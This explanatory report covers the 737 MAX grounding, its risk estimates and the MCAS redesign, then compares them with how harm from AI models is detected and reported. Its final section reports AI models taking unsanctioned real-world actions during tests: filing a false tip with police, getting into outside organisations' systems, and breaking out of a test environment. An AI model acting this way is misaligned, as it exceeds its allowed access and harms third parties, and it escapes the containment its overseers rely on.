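The evidence still did not establish a cause. The FAA found only "some similarities" between the accidents and a possible shared cause. EASA had acted the previous evening because it could not rule one out. The two agencies ended up applying similar standards of proof, but the FAA first wanted to see the similarities in flight data.

### The engineers who wanted to act sooner

Individual FAA engineers in Seattle recommended a grounding before Wednesday because the two accidents looked alike, but officials in Seattle and at headquarters decided to wait for more detailed data. The Inspector General's office reported this in April 2023 after reviewing emails and interviewing officials, according to Associated Press' *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023).

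One engineer had started an analysis that put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An FAA official said it suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days if nothing changed. The engineer did not complete the analysis and managers never reviewed it, because the agency lacked detailed flight data.

Press accounts leave out which guideline the engineer used, but the two figures fit the guideline for individual risk, 1 death per 10 million flight hours. Thirteen times that is 1.3 per million. At that rate, a fleet of 387 aircraft, each flying about nine and a half hours a day, a plausible workload for a short-haul jet, would have a 25% chance of a crash in 60 days. If this is the right guideline, the risk was also above 1 per million, the level at which the FAA's draft handbook calls for considering urgent action.

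For a fleet of 387, a 25% chance of a crash in 60 days equals about one crash per 220 aircraft-years. The FAA's December analysis had implied one per 9,350. The engineer's estimated crash rate was therefore about 42 times higher, and much closer to the actual record of one crash per 145 aircraft-years. Anyone at the FAA could have reached a similar figure on 10 March by dividing the fleet's time in service by two. Detailed flight data would help show whether both crashes had the same cause, but the FAA didn't need it to see that the MAX was crashing far too often.

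Several FAA engineers advised a grounding and their managers chose to wait, but the advice came from individuals and the only calculation behind it was unfinished. News organisations disagreed about whether the managers had overruled the engineers, though these facts are largely undisputed. CNN's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* (Wallace) reported that they had, while AVweb emphasised that officials had merely wanted better data.

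The Inspector General's office found that the FAA had followed outdated processes. HSToday reports that the FAA had not updated the order and guidance behind them for more than ten years, and that its engineers did not all receive the same training. The process was designed to leave much to the engineers' judgement. The office recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions, add current safety data to the TARAM handbook, including data from abroad, and train both the engineers who do the analyses and the managers who review them. The FAA accepted all seven of the office's recommendations.

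The lack of a written process probably mattered in those three days, because nobody was required to decide by a deadline, specify how similar two crashes had to be to justify a grounding, or send the Administrator an unfinished estimate of a 25% risk.

### Waiting for data or acting on resemblance

Elwell defended waiting mainly by arguing that a regulator who grounds an aircraft for a definite reason knows what has to change before it can fly again. He told the senators that the United States and Canada were the first countries to ground the MAX on the basis of data. He said other regulators had no data to offer when the FAA asked, and some later wanted the FAA's advice on when to lift their bans.

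This is a reasonable concern about how a grounding ends, but it is a weaker reason to delay one, because better evidence was coming. Searchers recovered both flight recorders on 11 March, and French investigators received them on 14 March. On 17 March, Ethiopia's transport minister reported a "clear similarity" with Lion Air 610. A regulator that had grounded the MAX on 11 March would have had evidence from the recorders by 17 March. If that evidence had pointed to an unrelated cause, airlines would have lost about a week of flying.

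Elwell also had evidence in the aircraft's favour. Data from more than 50,000 MAX flights in the United States and Canada showed no MCAS malfunction. FAA staff had reviewed 24 pilots' reports about the MAX and attributed none of them to MCAS. The heads of three pilots' organisations told Elwell they were confident in the aircraft and their training. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the pilots' reports, disagreed with Elwell and called them "chilling".

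The clean record on those flights was weak evidence that the aircraft was safe. The FAA's December inputs implied one malfunction in roughly 136,000 flights, assuming each aircraft flew four times a day. At that rate, there was about a 69% chance of no malfunctions in 50,000 flights, so the record would probably have been clean even if every malfunction led to a crash. The pilots' confidence was also weak evidence, because almost none of them had experienced the failure.

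A regulator could have used the same December figures to estimate the chance that MCAS caused the second crash before receiving any flight data. The fleet made about 160,000 flights between the two crashes. If a typical airliner has one fatal accident in 3 million flights, causes other than MCAS should have produced about 0.055 crashes in that time. Comparing this with the number expected from MCAS gives the chance that MCAS was responsible when nothing else is known about the crash.

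| Crews that fail to cope with MCAS | MCAS crashes expected between 29 October and 10 March | Chance that MCAS caused the second crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.12 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.6 | 92% |

Even on the FAA's optimistic assumption about crews, there was almost a 1 in 5 chance that the fault it had been trying to contain since November had destroyed another aircraft. The Ethiopian aircraft had also crashed within minutes of take-off, like the Lion Air one, which made MCAS a more likely cause. The estimated rate of crashes from other causes is rough, and a new type might have other undiscovered defects, but if one of those had just killed 157 people, that would also have been a reason to stop flying the aircraft.

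If regulators ground an aircraft because two crashes look alike, and the resemblance turns out to be a coincidence, airlines cancel flights unnecessarily and people may take the next warning less seriously. Regulators would often make this mistake if they grounded every type that suffered two accidents in a few years, since a large fleet will have unrelated crashes. But the MAX was a new aircraft with a small fleet, a known and unrepaired fault, and two similar crashes less than five months apart. By Monday this was enough to justify a temporary grounding.

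The FAA's delay did little harm. The 74 US aircraft stayed in service for about 57 hours between the Chinese deadline on Monday and Trump's announcement. At the crash rate in the unfinished analysis, the chance of one of them crashing in that time was about 1 in 460, which is small compared with the risk the agency had accepted over the previous four months. But the FAA did not know on Monday that it would have a usable track by Wednesday. Aireon's last satellites had been in orbit for only two months, and the company was still testing them. Without Aireon's data, officials who insisted on flight data would have had to wait for the recorders.

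### Why no aircraft slipped through

Regulators could stop every MAX because an airliner is hard to hide and hard to operate without other people's cooperation. Each one has a serial number and an entry in a national register. One day after the crash, the FAA could tell other regulators how many MAXs existed and name every operator. The few aircraft that Boeing had not delivered were parked at known airfields.

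The 59 operators had an average of fewer than seven MAXs each, so a regulator could ground its whole national fleet by reaching only a few companies. The fines in the FAA's order were modest, at up to $13,333 a flight for an individual or small business and $1,466 for a pilot. But the agency could also revoke an airline's operating certificate, which would ground its entire fleet. Airlines had little reason to risk that to keep a handful of MAXs in service, and many had parked theirs before anyone ordered them to.

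An airliner also cannot cross a continent unnoticed, because air traffic controllers expect a flight plan and can follow its transponder. On 11 June 2019 Norwegian tried to move an empty MAX from Málaga to Stockholm. Germany refused it entry to its airspace, and the crew diverted to an airport in France. After the MAX returned to service, the FAA began using Aireon's satellites to follow the model's flights worldwide, while Aireon watched for events such as rapid descents, according to AIAA's *FAA Utilizes ADS-B Flight Data from Aireon to Follow All 737 MAX* (2021).

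It also helped that MCAS could hurt people only while an aircraft was flying, so the danger ended when the last one landed. Nobody had to repair the software first, or even agree on what was wrong with it. The FAA could let the 30 or so aircraft in US airspace finish their flights because that added only a few hours of exposure, and ordering them all to land at once would have created other risks.

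Airlines could manage without the MAX by using older 737s or other types on some routes and canceling flights on others. The MAX was making about 8,600 flights a week when regulators grounded it, but even Southwest, which had the largest MAX fleet, had only 34 of the planes. If the same fault had affected every 737, regulators would have had to weigh much greater disruption and might have acted more slowly.

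Regulators allowed a few closely controlled exceptions. The FAA could permit flights without passengers for purposes such as storage, repair or testing. Canada approved eleven flights in August and September 2019, partly to keep Air Canada's senior training pilots qualified, because the airline had no earlier 737s for them to fly. In October, Icelandair flew two MAXs to Spain for the winter, keeping their flaps extended the whole way as a precaution against MCAS.

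### What the grounding cost

Boeing bore most of the direct cost. Estimates put its fines, compensation and legal fees at about $20 billion, and its indirect losses from some 1,200 cancelled orders at more than $60 billion. These figures include more than the cost of the 13 March grounding order, because the crashes had their own consequences and some airlines would have cancelled orders anyway when the pandemic reduced air travel in 2020. Most of the cost of the grounding came from its length of 20 months, which depended on how long Boeing needed to produce an acceptable repair.

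Airlines lost revenue and then sought compensation. Southwest estimated that the grounding reduced its operating income by $828 million in 2019. Boeing settled with airlines one by one, often on confidential terms. In January 2021, it reached an agreement with the US Department of Justice that resolved a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The agreement included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of those who died and a penalty of $243.6 million. Passengers whose flights were cancelled also bore some of the cost, most of which was never charged to Boeing.

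## Repairing the software and returning the aircraft to service

MCAS has not caused a crash since 10 March 2019. Until late 2020, this was because the MAX was grounded. The grounding left the fault in every aircraft, so it protected passengers only while it lasted. Since the MAX returned to service, passengers have depended on the redesign.

If Boeing had removed MCAS, it would have had to replace it with something similar, because without it the MAX does not fully meet the rules on handling near a stall. But flight tests described in EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) confirmed that the aircraft stays stable and can land safely without MCAS. Boeing could therefore design the software to switch itself off whenever its inputs looked wrong.

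### The three changes to MCAS

MCAS now compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time after the flaps come up, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight. According to the FAA, Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The readings on both aircraft that crashed differed by far more than that, so the comparison would have disabled MCAS.

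MCAS now also starts only if the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and while the pilot is flying manually. On both flights that crashed, the faulty vane was already reading high when the crew retracted the flaps, so this condition alone would probably have prevented the first activation.

The comparison cannot detect a vane that is wrong by less than 5.5 degrees. To limit the effect of a reading that swings up and down, the software uses the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result. If the readings are 3 and 7 degrees and the previous result was 4, it uses 4.

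The second change limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Pilots can still interrupt it with the trim switches, but this no longer resets it. When they release the switches, MCAS can complete only what is left of the original command, which never exceeds 2.5 degrees in total. It cannot start again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. With this change, a vane stuck high could have caused at most one nose-down command on the Lion Air flight, where the trim moved more than 30 times.

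Finally, Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer if it still activates repeatedly. The software compares the stabilizer's position with where it was at the first activation, and shuts MCAS down before the difference becomes too large for pilots to fly level using the control column alone. The Ethiopian pilots had lost that ability by the end of their flight. Unlike on the KC-46 tanker, pulling the column back still does not stop MCAS, but pilots can now overcome MCAS by doing so.

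MCAS still relies on a single sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other and discards its reading. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because any false activation would be limited to one command.

### Alerts, checklists, training and wiring

The new display software makes the alert for disagreeing vanes work on every MAX. The FAA made this repair mandatory because the revised checklists rely on the alert.

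Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures. The checklist for a runaway stabilizer now covers any trim movement that is wrong for the flight conditions, even if it stops and starts. Pilots must memorise steps to control speed with the thrust levers and reduce the load on the column with electric trim. It also includes a note that slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn by hand. These changes are directly relevant to the Ethiopian flight, where thrust stayed high and the crew cut power to the electric trim while the stabilizer was far out of position.

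The changes address different steps in the two accidents, and some address failures that played no part in either.

| Change | Step in the accidents that it breaks |
|---|---|
| Calibration check after repair, and a test of both vanes before each aircraft returned | A miscalibrated vane goes into service |
| Comparison of the two vanes | A false reading activates MCAS |
| One activation per rise in the angle of attack | MCAS acts again after the pilots trim against it |
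| Limit on total stabilizer movement | The column can no longer hold the nose up |
| Working alert on every aircraft | Engineers do not learn that the vanes disagree |
| New checklists and simulator training | The crew does not recognise the failure, or cuts the power too early |
| Cross-check between the flight control computers | None; it stops a computer fault from moving the stabilizer |
| Separation of the trim wiring | None; it stops a short circuit from moving the stabilizer |

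Pilots also had to practise in a simulator before flying the MAX again, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. The changes to MCAS matter more than the training because they work even if the crew does nothing. The FAA's human-factors tests of the new design used only four airline crews, each flying at least four of seven failure scenarios. If 1 crew in 10 would mishandle a failure, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that all four crews handled it correctly. A sample that small could reveal a confusing procedure but could not have justified relying on pilots again to handle failures.

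### Why the repair took 20 months

On 27 March 2019, two weeks after the FAA grounded the aircraft, Boeing publicly presented all three MCAS changes, including the 5.5-degree threshold. Its forecast of a quick fix was therefore plausible for writing the MCAS changes, but it left out the time needed to find out what else could move the stabilizer and to convince regulators who no longer trusted Boeing's safety analysis.

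The FAA first focused on when MCAS activated and reset. It then widened the review to the Speed Trim System, which contains MCAS and adjusts the stabilizer as the aircraft's speed changes. In June 2019, simulator tests showed that a rare failure inside one of the flight control computers could drive the stabilizer the wrong way, and that the aircraft's safety then depended on pilots reacting quickly. The FAA had decided not to allow that kind of dependence.

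Boeing therefore had to change how the two computers worked together. Previously, one computer commanded the stabilizer on each flight and the other did not check it. Now both calculate the trim command from the same data. If a computer's output differs from the calculated command for a total of one second, the other computer blocks it and takes over. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer moves only about a quarter of a degree in that time.

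During Boeing's test flights, this change caused a warning light for the stabilizer trim to come on because the two computers were receiving slightly different data. Boeing had to revise the software again.

The review also found that some wires controlling the stabilizer ran too close together, so a short circuit could have moved the stabilizer without a command. A 2007 US rule, which applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s, requires more separation. The FAA had certified the MAX without noticing that it broke this rule. Mechanics had to reroute wires in 12 areas of each aircraft.

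Certification took longer because the FAA did the work it had previously delegated to Boeing. More than 40 of its staff worked on the project full time, for a total of over 60,000 hours. The FAA also required Boeing to combine its safety analyses of the Speed Trim System in one document, so that FAA engineers could follow a failure from one system to the next. HSToday reported that the Department of Transportation's Inspector General later recommended making such combined assessments part of the rules or guidance for future airliners.

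EASA made its own assessment, and regulators in Canada and Brazil also reviewed the changes. The pandemic limited EASA's access to Boeing's engineering simulator, so for one failure it relied partly on tests by the other authorities.

According to FAA statements (2021), the agency's pilots completed the certification flights on 1 July 2020. The agency still had to publish the proposed directive for 45 days of comment, evaluate the training with foreign regulators and review the final documents. These last formal steps took 140 days, almost a quarter of the grounding.

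Boeing and the regulators spent some of the 20 months on hazards that had not contributed to either crash. EASA's findings support fixing these hazards before the MAX flew again, although a regulator might have let the rewiring wait, since earlier 737s had flown for decades without the new wiring separation. EASA checked Boeing's hazard assessments for six other systems and found no unsafe condition, but doubted that Boeing had followed accepted practice. In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in the development of MCAS were not isolated.

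### The coached simulator test

In December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced one of the recertification tests. The test measured how quickly two FAA pilots responded to an MCAS failure in a simulator. According to a whistleblower, Boeing officials told the pilots just beforehand to "get right on that pickle switch", meaning the electric trim switch. One pilot reacted in about four seconds, the time Boeing had assumed, and the other took about sixteen.

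The committee's investigators concluded that the Boeing and FAA officials involved had set out to confirm the four-second assumption. The report gives two incompatible dates for the earlier trials, July 2019 and more than a year after the second crash. July 2019 must be right, because the whistleblower ran further trials in response and emailed the results on 7 August 2019. In those further trials, three airline crews flying an older 737 simulator without MCAS took seven to eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabilizer and 49 to 62 seconds to correct it, and all three recovered.

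The FAA replied that the report "contains a number of unsubstantiated allegations", according to DW. ARY News' *Boeing 'inappropriately coached' pilots in 737 MAX testing* reports that the FAA said it was confident that the design changes, which it and its partners had independently approved, had dealt with the safety issues behind the accidents. Boeing said it had learned many hard lessons from the accidents, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020).

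Neither reply addresses the specific charge. A second FAA employee confirmed the details to the investigators. A government lawyer then stopped another employee, whom the investigators believed to be the slower pilot, from answering questions about the test. The evidence that someone coached the pilots is therefore fairly good, though it comes from interviews rather than a recording.

The coaching damages the FAA's credibility more than it weakens the case for the redesign. Even a pilot who had been told what to do took sixteen seconds to react, longer than the original MCAS took to finish a full nose-down command. With the new software, a false reading from one vane should not activate MCAS at all. If MCAS did activate, a pilot who reacted that slowly could still hold the nose up with the column.

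### Returning country by country

On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted its grounding order and replaced its November 2018 directive, which contained only instructions for pilots, with one that required design changes. Other countries decided for themselves when to let the aircraft fly again.

| Date | Country or region | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2020 | United States | FAA lifts the grounding |
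| 9 December 2020 | Brazil | Gol operates the first passenger flight since the grounding |
| 29 December 2020 | United States | American Airlines resumes passenger flights |
| 20 January 2021 | Canada | Transport Canada lifts its ban |
| 27 January 2021 | European Union | EASA clears the aircraft |
| 13 January 2023 | China | China Southern operates the first Chinese commercial flight since the grounding |

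Even after a regulator lifted its ban, airlines could not return an aircraft to service until they had installed the software, rerouted the wires, tested the vanes, trained their pilots and brought the aircraft out of long storage. EASA also required each aircraft to make a flight without passengers first. The FAA inspected new MAXs individually before certifying them, and did not let Boeing resume issuing some of those certificates until September 2025.

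Canada and Europe added a procedure that the FAA had not adopted, which lets pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence the stick shaker when a faulty vane sets it off. The redesign of MCAS did not remove this distraction, because a faulty vane can still set off false alerts. In simulator tests, EASA had found that the old procedure for unreliable airspeed gave the crew too much work.

EASA also prohibited a type of approach that requires very precise navigation and is often used near high ground. Boeing had not run suitable tests of how a failed vane would affect the aircraft's accuracy on such an approach, and EASA's own trials did not fully settle its concerns. EASA raised the minimum height for using the autopilot as well, allowing pilots a full second to recognise a malfunction instead of the half second Boeing had assumed.

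### The record since 2020

Boeing had delivered about 1,700 MAXs by the end of 2024 and more than 2,000 by the end of 2025. Allowing for aircraft that stayed parked after the FAA's decision, the fleet probably flew at least 3,000 aircraft-years, or more than 4 million flights, between its return to service and the end of 2024. That is about ten times as much flying as before the grounding.

At the crash rates estimated for the original aircraft, about 9 to 21 MAXs would have crashed in that time. Since the MAX returned to service, no investigation has attributed a crash to MCAS, and there is no public record of the software repeatedly forcing the nose down on a false reading.

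The absence of crashes would be weaker evidence that the repair worked if the FAA had been right to assume, in December 2018, that 99 crews in 100 would cope with a malfunction. Even the old software would then have been expected to cause only about 0.3 crashes in 3,000 aircraft-years. The absence of malfunctions is better evidence. The same FAA analysis implied that a bad vane would have set off the old MCAS on about 32 flights. If vanes failed only a tenth as often as the FAA assumed, the expected number would still be about three, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 4%.

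Together with the design itself, this is strong evidence that the original fault is gone. A single false reading can no longer make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The evidence that no other fault could move the stabilizer is weaker, because it rests on analysis and simulation of failures too rare to appear in a few years of service.

### Disputes that remain

EASA wanted a further improvement to the angle-of-attack system. Boeing agreed to build it into the 737-10, the largest MAX, and to fit it to aircraft already in service. The added system estimates the angle from other flight data, giving the computers a third value to compare with the readings from the two vanes. With only two readings, a computer can detect that they disagree but often can't identify which one is wrong.

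In December 2022, Congress required this system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10 to modify their existing MAXs, so any delay in certifying it also delays these improvements.

The same law let Boeing keep the older style of cockpit alerts on the MAX, although EASA reported that current standards would have led to a modern centralised system. The FAA pointed to more than 170 million flight hours on the previous 737 generation as evidence that the alerts work. That record is reassuring about common failures, but less so about a crew facing several misleading alerts at once just after take-off.

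Doubts also remain about the hand wheel that the Ethiopian first officer could not turn. The FAA required tests and found the force needed to turn it acceptable up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed, but the Ethiopian aircraft was above that speed when he tried. The new checklist tells pilots to control their speed, so being able to turn the wheel still depends on the crew.

Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, argues that regulators focused on the design and paid too little attention to poor electrical work during production. His concern gained some support in April 2021, when Boeing advised airlines to stop flying certain MAXs because of a manufacturing problem that could affect a backup power control unit. Factory defects could make sensors fail more often, but the redesigned MCAS should shut down when a sensor fails.

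The most immediate warnings concern the engine device that can send smoke into the cockpit or cabin after a bird strike. According to AviationPros, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had followed its policy after two such events in 2023. The Inspector General also found that simulators did not adequately reproduce the device's effects or the smoke, and considered pilots still "vulnerable" without better guidance. The Inspector General urged the FAA to monitor how long the permanent fix would take to reach every MAX, since each new aircraft Boeing builds adds to the work.

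## Noticing that one AI model is causing harm in many places

Nobody could overlook the crash of Lion Air 610. Controllers had been talking to the pilots minutes earlier, an international convention required an investigation, and the aircraft carried recorders built to survive the impact. The FAA issued a directive covering every MAX within nine days. The same MCAS failure on the aircraft's flight the evening before was easier to overlook, because the crew landed safely and the engineers in Jakarta worked from an incomplete list of symptoms.

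Mistakes by AI models are often more like that earlier flight. The models here are mostly language models, which write text or computer code in response to written requests. If a doctor prescribes a wrong dose that a model suggested, the patient's decline may look like the illness getting worse. A bank may refuse a loan without telling the applicant that a model rated the application. A programmer who finds a security hole in old code may be unable to tell whether a colleague or a model wrote it. Before anyone can consider withdrawing a faulty model, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to that model.

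### Tracing a wrong answer to a model

Suppose a hospital discovers that a patient received ten times the right dose and that the doctor had consulted an AI assistant. The hospital may not know which model answered, because the company that sells the assistant may rent its model from a developer, send different questions to different models, or have moved to a newer version since the error. Once the hospital identifies the model, it still has to work out whether the model was at fault.

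| Where the error began | Who else is at risk |
|---|---|
| The doctor mistyped the question or misread the answer | Few other people |
| The assistant looked up a document that was wrong | Anyone relying on that document |
| The assistant's maker gave the model bad instructions | Users of that assistant |
| The model itself | Users of every product built on it |

The test that identified the fault common to MAX aircraft also works for AI models. If the same question produces the same error in another product built on the same model, the fault is probably in the model. Anyone with access can try this in minutes if the hospital saved the question.

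Repeating a question a few times is not enough to rule out a fault in the model, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model gets a question wrong 1 time in 50, a hospital that asks it five times has a 90% chance of getting five correct answers, and would then probably blame the doctor. The hospital would need to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

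### One model behind many products

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and customers reach it over a network, so thousands of products can use a single set of weights. Those products have different names, owners and users, but they share the model's faults, much as the MAX aircraft flown by 59 operators shared the faults of MCAS.

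Faults can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the new model can inherit defects that attackers could exploit. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, models made by two other companies. Ordinary mistakes could presumably spread this way too. If they do, correcting the original model will not correct the models already trained on its answers.

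Copies of one language model do not make exactly the same mistakes, because their answers vary with the wording of a question and with chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal argument that errors become perfectly correlated when institutions share a model, which is too strong for language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between copies' errors on 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions. On a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical, copies of the same model averaged 0.68, with Llama copies at 0.59 and Mistral copies at 0.83.

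A standard formula converts this into a number of independent opinions, where *n* is the number of copies and *ρ* is the correlation:

Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For ten copies and a correlation of 0.68, the result is 10 ÷ 7.12, or about 1.4. Ten copies working together got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. A doctor who checks an AI assistant's surprising answer against a colleague's assistant therefore learns little if both use the same model.

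### Mistakes that different models share

A second opinion from another developer's model helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

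| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to make the same ones.

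Customers may also be unable to tell that two models are very similar. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. A company that bought both for safety would have had almost no protection against those errors.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a question with one tempting wrong answer can mislead models that have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. The 60% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many defects models share. But the basic finding has other support. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure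 Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts for each particular pair.

The same problem appears in programming tests, which don't have multiple-choice answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 12 models 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

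Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated with each other at about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may explain part of this, because if a person underrates a good applicant, every model that rates the applicant correctly will differ in the same direction. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to interview the top quarter of applicants, and about 20% of applicants got no interview. Random selection would have excluded only 0.3%. But some of the applicants excluded in the simulation were presumably unsuitable for the job, so it shows agreement between employers more than error.

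None of these studies observed physical harm. The researchers used exam questions, forecasts, résumés and programming tests. The main figures from Kim and colleagues show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Some shared errors, such as one about medieval history, may never hurt anyone. To estimate injuries, a researcher would also need to know how often people ask the question in real life and act on the wrong answer, and how often a pharmacist or other safeguard fails to catch the mistake.

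Companies often use one AI model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model as a judge, it overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This kind of automated check is therefore worst at detecting the most widespread errors.

### How long detection has taken

The clearest published delays in finding and reporting harm come from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. In July 2026 it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia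 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The 81-day delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the submission and the time it took to report it.

The tip had little effect. Police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this group of incidents as minimal. But because the spam filter had blocked the tip, the police had no reason to ask where it came from, just as the safe landing in Jakarta made the MCAS malfunction look less serious.

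Another set of incidents went unnoticed for even longer. During security tests, Claude models gained access to the computer systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a similar problem with its own models, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and that staff had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

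The earliest incidents had therefore gone undetected for 12 to 16 weeks, although the evidence was in Anthropic's records. Nobody searched for it until another company's announcement gave them a reason to. Similarly, Boeing had the ten-second simulator result in its files for years before the MAX crashes.

These cases cannot show how long detection usually takes, because they come from one company that chose to publish them, and incidents that a company never discovers go unreported. They also involved actions on websites and networks, which leave clearer traces than bad advice does. However, the security tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic usually applies to released models, so Anthropic might have noticed similar behaviour sooner in a released model.

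### What developers have to report

Aviation law requires reports of some dangerous events even when nobody is hurt. A US airline must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain malfunctions, including flight control system failures. A manufacturer generally has 24 hours to tell the FAA after determining that a reportable defect has occurred. Most AI reporting duties have a higher threshold, a longer deadline or both.

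| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation accident rules | Airlines | Accidents and listed malfunctions | Immediately | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | On the books, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
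| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

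The EU's reporting duty is the closest match for the hospital or the bank, because the AI Act's high-risk category includes systems for assessing creditworthiness and many AI medical devices. Under the Act's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days run from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate rules cover injury reports.

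Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not list it among the provisions it postpones. But the regulation does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73's reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it can have little effect before then. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, written before the final vote, also treats incident reporting as part of the delayed regime. Most systems already on the market at those dates will come under the rules only if their designs later change significantly.

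The separate duty to report serious incidents already applies to the largest general-purpose models. The European Commission has issued a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The duty could reveal a fault in the model itself, whichever product it appears in, but the developer has to hear of the harm first.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, CalMatters (2025) reported. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The law mainly concerns catastrophes, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss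 of control and malicious misuse as examples of what developers must report. A model that recommended the same wrong dose in a hundred clinics would probably not qualify.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover OpenAI's July incident, in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

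New York's deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also adopted California's definition of a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has enacted incident reporting too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These state laws may not last, because senators have drafted a federal bill that would override them, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

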